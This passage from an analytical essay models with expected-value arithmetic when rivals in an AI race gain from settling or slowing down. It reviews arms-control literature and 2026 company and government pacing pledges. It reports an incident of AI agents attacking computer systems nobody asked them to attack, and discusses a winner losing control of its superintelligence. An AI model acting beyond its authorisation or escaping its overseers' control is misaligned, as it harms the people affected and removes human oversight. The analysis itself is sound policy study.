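Let k be the fraction of a share's value that a party keeps after any threats and competition. A linear valuer should settle when

ks(1 − x_S) > p(1 − x_R).

With an even chance of winning, a 20% race risk and a safe half share, settling is worth 0.5k and racing is worth 0.4, so racing is better if k is below 0.8. The commenter's estimate would put k at exactly 0.8, but one person's guess about space warfare is weak evidence.

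The table gives the lowest k at which a party should accept a share equal to its chance of winning.

| Race risk | Safe settlement | Settlement with half the race risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

At a race risk of 10%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, a linear valuer shouldn't accept even a safe settlement if it expects to lose more than a tenth of its share's value. A party can expect a loss that large even if it thinks erosion is unlikely. If it sees a 30% chance that competition will leave only a fifth of the value, the fraction it expects to keep is k = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is too low to justify settling even at a 20% race risk.

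Bargaining over the division can't fix this if both sides lose value at the same rate. Whatever their odds of winning the race, their reservation shares for a safe settlement add up to (1 − x_R)/k, so they have something to bargain over only if k is greater than 1 − x_R. With a 20% race risk and a k of 0.9, they have about 11% of all resources to bargain over, compared with 20% if k were 1.

Gains from trade can instead push k above 1. If a common good is worth 0.6 to each of two equal parties, a half share is worth 1.2 times its size. If competition then destroyed 30% of that value, k would be 0.84, and settling would still be slightly better than an even race with a 20% risk.

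### Whether a winner would keep the value of victory

A single winner's values may also be bad or drift over time, which the calculation so far ignores. If victory would keep a fraction k_W of the value, racing is worth k_W·p(1 − x_R). In the 50–50 race with a 20% risk, a safe half share is then better whenever k/k_W is above 0.8. If division and victory would each lose 30% of the value, the losses cancel out. If k is 0.75 and victory has a 15% chance of ending in a worthless tyranny, k_W is 0.85, so settling is worth 0.375 and racing is worth 0.34.

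Assadi lists a world government as one of three ways to prevent erosion, but he takes the danger of tyranny seriously. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its leaders would see no better system abroad and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. He also mentions Robin Hanson's concern that a world government without competitors might slowly decay. Even defeating every rival on Earth might not end competition for good, since it would return if civilisations from different planets met.

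Concentrated power also makes it less likely that anyone with good values has influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a small group in control may not include anyone who holds the best moral view, in which case nobody could trade to promote it. This matters especially to longtermists who support one side in a race but wouldn't lead it. They would be relying on whoever was in charge when their side won, and that person might resemble the immortal dictator in *Beyond Existential Risk*, who learns what is good but doesn't care about it.

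### Restricting threats and competition

Rivals could also try to keep k high through the terms of the settlement. They could agree not to create agents with locust-like values or harm what the other side cares about to pressure it. They could also limit how fast each side colonises space or builds up its military. Such terms would amount to the strong coordination that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future.

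A ban on threats would be difficult to write. Most legal systems prohibit blackmail, but none prohibits every threat to destroy something others value, and *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that an objective line between what is banned and what is allowed may be very hard to find. Enforcing limits on competition would raise the same problems as enforcing the division itself. The limits would also have to apply within each power, because locust-like values could develop there too. Carlsmith asks whether this much foresight and control is possible, and warns that attempting it could lead to oppression or stagnation. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least against locusts.

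Suppose a party has even odds of winning a race and the race risk is 20%, so racing is worth 0.4. If k is 0.7, a safe half share is worth only 0.35, and the party should race. Restrictions that raised k to 0.9 would make the share worth 0.45, and the party should then settle unless the restrictions themselves add more than an 11% risk of permanent tyranny or some equally bad outcome. The parties would need to agree on the restrictions early, because agents that already valued expansion for its own sake would have no reason to accept them.

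## Agreements that slow the race without dividing the future

Most current proposals for managing the AI race would change how fast or how carefully developers work but not settle who gets the resources that advanced AI makes available, so the winner would still take everything. A power that dislikes risk would therefore miss out on most of what Moorhouse's deal offers it, but a linear valuer would lose nothing. An agreement about pace also has to last only until somebody wins, whereas a settlement must bind the winner afterwards.

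### The price of slowing down

Slowing down may cost a party some of its chance of winning. Let p′ be its win probability after the slowdown, and x′ the risk of existential catastrophe. A linear valuer should agree to slow down if

p′(1 − x′) > p(1 − x_R).

Suppose a leader has a 70% chance of winning, and a slowdown would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the leader can accept the slowdown if its new chance of winning, p′, is above 0.56 ÷ 0.9, or about 62%. That allows a drop of almost 8 percentage points.

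A party should give up at most a fraction (x_R − x′)/(1 − x′) of its win probability for a slower race. In this example that is 11%, whatever the party's odds. The leader's rival starts at 30% and can accept anything above about 26.7%. Since one side's loss is the other's gain, both prefer the slower race if it leaves the leader with a chance between about 62% and 73%. The bargaining range for a settlement with the same 10% risk is exactly as wide, but in a settlement the parties bargain over galaxies rather than odds of winning.

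The table gives the lowest win probability a party should accept after slowing down. The last row uses the two risks from Gan's scenario in which a developer puts safety research first.

| Risk before and after | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 28.4% | 47.4% | 66.3% | 85.3% |
| 20% to 15% | 28.2% | 47.1% | 65.9% | 84.7% |
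| 20% to 10% | 26.7% | 44.4% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| 50% to 25% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 75% to 8% | 8.2% | 13.6% | 19.0% | 24.5% |

For small changes, a party needs to gain at least (1 − x_R)/p percentage points of safety for each point of win probability it gives up, where x_R is the race risk and p is the party's chance of winning. With a 20% race risk, that is about 1.1 points for a party with a 70% chance of winning, 2.7 points for one with 30%, and 16 points for one with 5%. Developers far behind the leaders therefore need much more safety in return for each point they give up.

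The same test works for a party that slows down alone, with p′ as its chance of finishing first and x′ as the risk from its own system. A party that doesn't value a rival's victory doesn't need the rival's AI to become safer. But its chance of finishing first will probably fall much further if nobody else slows down.

### Why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons

In an early outline of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong compare a race towards self-improving AI with the race for nuclear weapons. They conclude that controlling AI would benefit states more but would be harder.

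The gains are larger than with nuclear weapons partly because a small lead in AI could matter more. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and no early lead let one country disarm the others. But if AI systems began designing their successors, a rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. Deterrence also makes one more nuclear power tolerable, while a single state developing such AI would put every other state at risk of domination or an accident.

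AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the danger of an accident during development. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong therefore think history offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a large risk of global catastrophe. They expect that developers with plenty of time could avoid the worst risks by abandoning dangerous approaches, but that in a race the powers least worried about risk would tend to take the lead.

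The main obstacle to such agreements is checking compliance. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout each country. Punishment would also be less effective, because a state that secretly won the race could withstand any sanctions that followed. They thought a ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk, because ordinary AI research brings large economic benefits.

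Part of this is out of date, because frontier AI now depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide, but the point about punishment still applies.

### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before China does. The first is that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. This requires a leap in capability too sudden for rivals to keep up with, and the ability to defeat nuclear retaliation. The second is that states are rational, understand what ASI could do and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

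A race could start a war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent to a rival's ASI might attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the ASI was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. It would have less reason to attack if it didn't understand ASI, but then it wouldn't be racing. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. A country might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a country that can't steal its rival's research has more reason to destroy it.

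The winner could also lose control of its ASI. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for this, but argue that it is more likely and more serious if the assumptions behind racing are true. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it. A leap in capability sudden enough to give a state a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

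Even if the state kept control of the ASI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. An American project to defend democracy might therefore make a coup much easier. Doing the work quickly and in secret would further reduce public oversight.

A state must avoid all three dangers to get what it wanted from the race. Suppose it is certain to finish first, but has a 10% chance of losing the prize in a war, then a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, and then a 25% chance of falling under rulers who would waste the resources. Racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54 of the prize, so even this state should accept a guaranteed share of 55%.

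### Whether trust would be enough

Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state holds back only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

An actor that values resources linearly may face different incentives. Suppose two such rivals have even odds of winning if they both race or both slow down. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if both race and 10% if both slow down. If only one races, it has an 80% chance of winning, and the risk is still 20%.

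| What the two sides do | Score in *The Manhattan Trap* | Value to a linear valuer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 0.45 |
| Only this side races | 2 | 0.64 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.40 |

The linear valuer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It would keep to an agreement out of trust alone only if racing unilaterally carried a risk above about 44%, or if its rival could respond quickly enough to keep the valuer's chance of winning below about 56%.

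Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty under which states don't develop ASI. A state that cares only about survival could accept such a treaty indefinitely, but a linear valuer wants the cosmic resources that ASI might make available, so it would value restraint mainly as a way to build ASI more safely later.

*The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example in which fear of a rival justifies going ahead. The United States thinks building ASI now carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build ASI, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state concerned with its survival would build, and so would a linear valuer, because building now is worth 0.9 and waiting at most 0.8. If an agreement cut the chance that China would go ahead to 5%, waiting could be worth up to 0.95. The United States should then wait if it expects to build ASI later with less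 than about a 5% risk of losing control.

Such an agreement works only if each side can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that states rarely agree on arms control because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Inspections work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think an ASI project would meet both, because satellites could detect its data centres, and states could keep the computers that train it away from those that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further evidence.

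The five papers in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, are less optimistic about traditional arms control. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that AI falls in a "dead zone" where its civilian and military uses are too similar and too closely connected for inspectors to tell apart without learning a state's secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that would make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware.

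Events in 2026 also weaken the claim that an ASI project would look different from ordinary business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies across the industry have begun using AI to build the next generation of AI. Satellites can still find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is being used to serve customers or to design the next AI system.

### The case for keeping a lead

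Supporters of an American lead worry that an authoritarian state would use a decisive advantage to dominate everyone else, and that it might not honour an agreement. Slowing down is harder to justify for someone who considers that outcome worse than an empty universe. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning and considers its rival's victory half as bad as its own would be good. To cut the risk of an empty universe from 20% to 10%, it can let its chance of winning fall only to about 66%. If it instead considers its rival's victory half as good as its own, it can accept about 51%.

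A lead can also let a developer slow down to improve safety. A developer with a 90% chance of winning might slow down alone and still have an 85% chance. If this cut the risk from its own system from 20% to 10%, its expected share would rise from 0.72 to 0.765. Two evenly matched developers don't have this option. If one slowed down alone and its chance fell from 50% to 30%, its expected share would drop from 0.40 to 0.27, even with the same improvement in safety. Shulman and Armstrong add that a power with a decisive lead might use its early AI systems to enforce safety rules while it took later steps slowly.

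This seems to be the best argument for keeping a lead, and it holds even if the leader's values are no better than its rivals', provided the leader uses the lead to slow down. But the lead could instead provoke the attack that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. A national lead may also do little for safety if several companies in the leading country are racing one another.

Sarah Kreps argues separately that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because the main danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states don't know how strong their rivals are and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself causes the danger, because companies are already neglecting safety to compete. A linear valuer could accept Kreps's account of war and still want to slow down, if the loss of control that Brundage fears is the larger risk.

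In another of the papers, James Fearon, whose model of war appeared earlier, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. A state couldn't realistically test a disarming first strike, and its target could use decoys, isolate its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, the winner of the race wouldn't get everything, and losing would matter less. If the winner got 70% of all resources and the loser kept 30%, the leader in the first example could let its win probability fall from 70% to about 54%, compared with 62% if the winner took everything. But as Karl Mueller points out, states act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still start a war.

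### What companies have promised

In 2026, AI companies made several public commitments about pace. The people who made them don't describe themselves as linear valuers, but a linear valuer can still ask whether each commitment reduces risk enough to justify the lower chance of winning.

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On this arithmetic, a linear valuer has some reason to adopt the same policy, since a developer that pauses alone gives up much less if it has a lead. But if every developer adopted it, none would pause in a close race, when they might have the least time for safety.

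By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down, in an essay that links to a July open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

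Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Having evaluators doesn't slow anyone down, but they could report unsafe practices and make later promises about speed easier to check.

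OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, xAI's leader, Elon Musk, also supported Amodei. But he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model may prevent misuse, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies therefore face much the same conflict between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found among states.

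Anthropic took more concrete steps in November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial".

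Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from an extreme level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the year or two he asked for in September, although the true delay would be shorter because companies could keep doing research with older models.

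Even a brief wait must reduce risk enough to justify a lower chance of winning. Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of finishing first, its own system carries a 20% risk, and waiting alone lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point. If the developer values outcomes linearly, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 2 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether a 14-day wait would achieve that. Anthropic can also end the policy, since Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes his company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

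OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word in a text. If every developer followed such limits, each might keep roughly the same chance of winning while the risk fell, and any linear valuer would then gain.

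But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. The company says pausing its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position, and that a developer that slows down on its own can't tell whether others are doing the same. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had already warned in October that it would be hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

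None of these companies has offered its rivals a share of future resources. Altman and Brockman come closest. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they write that they want many companies to succeed rather than one "sole winner", but this guarantees nothing to a company that loses.

### What governments have agreed

The voluntary White House accord of September provides for safety audits but, as Gan pointed out, doesn't limit speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Audits could make each signatory's systems safer without changing who is ahead, which any linear valuer should welcome. But a company that ignored the accord might gain an advantage over those that followed it.

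Amodei therefore wants legislation. Besides the waiting period, he proposes letting regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He still opposes a pause, because he thinks that AI has great benefits, that developers can build it safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz replies that the last reason is weak because the American lead over China is so large, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

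An American law would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones, but a linear valuer could accept some slowing in exchange for lower risk. Suppose two American companies each have a 40% chance of finishing first and a Chinese company has a 20% chance. If the law cut the risk from each American system from 20% to 10%, each American company would still benefit as long as its chance of finishing first stayed above about 35.6%. The Chinese company's chance could therefore rise to almost 29% before the American companies stopped benefiting.

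Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An impartial longtermist can accept a long delay, but a ban that lasted forever might give up most of the cosmic resources, and so could count as an existential catastrophe.

In September, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The US–China dialogue's planned exchanges on testing and incidents could prevent some accidents, and evidence from one country might persuade the other that racing is more dangerous than it thought. But the dialogue doesn't limit the pace of development.

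A joint slowdown would also have to offer something to the side that is behind. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

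The inequality shows why a country that is behind might object. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance of winning, and a slowdown would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. If new chip restrictions came with the slowdown and raised the leader's chance to 75%, the follower's expected share would fall from 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. A follower that valued resources linearly should refuse. (If the leader would impose the restrictions anyway, they are already part of the odds in the race, and the follower should agree to slow down.)

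Guaranteeing the loser a small share could persuade the follower to accept the slowdown. If the two sides also agreed that the loser would receive 10% of all resources, the follower's expected share would be 0.9 × (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.27, compared with 0.24 from racing. The leader would expect 0.63, compared with 0.56 from racing. Both would therefore prefer this agreement to racing, provided that the follower could rely on the leader to hand over the 10% if the leader won.
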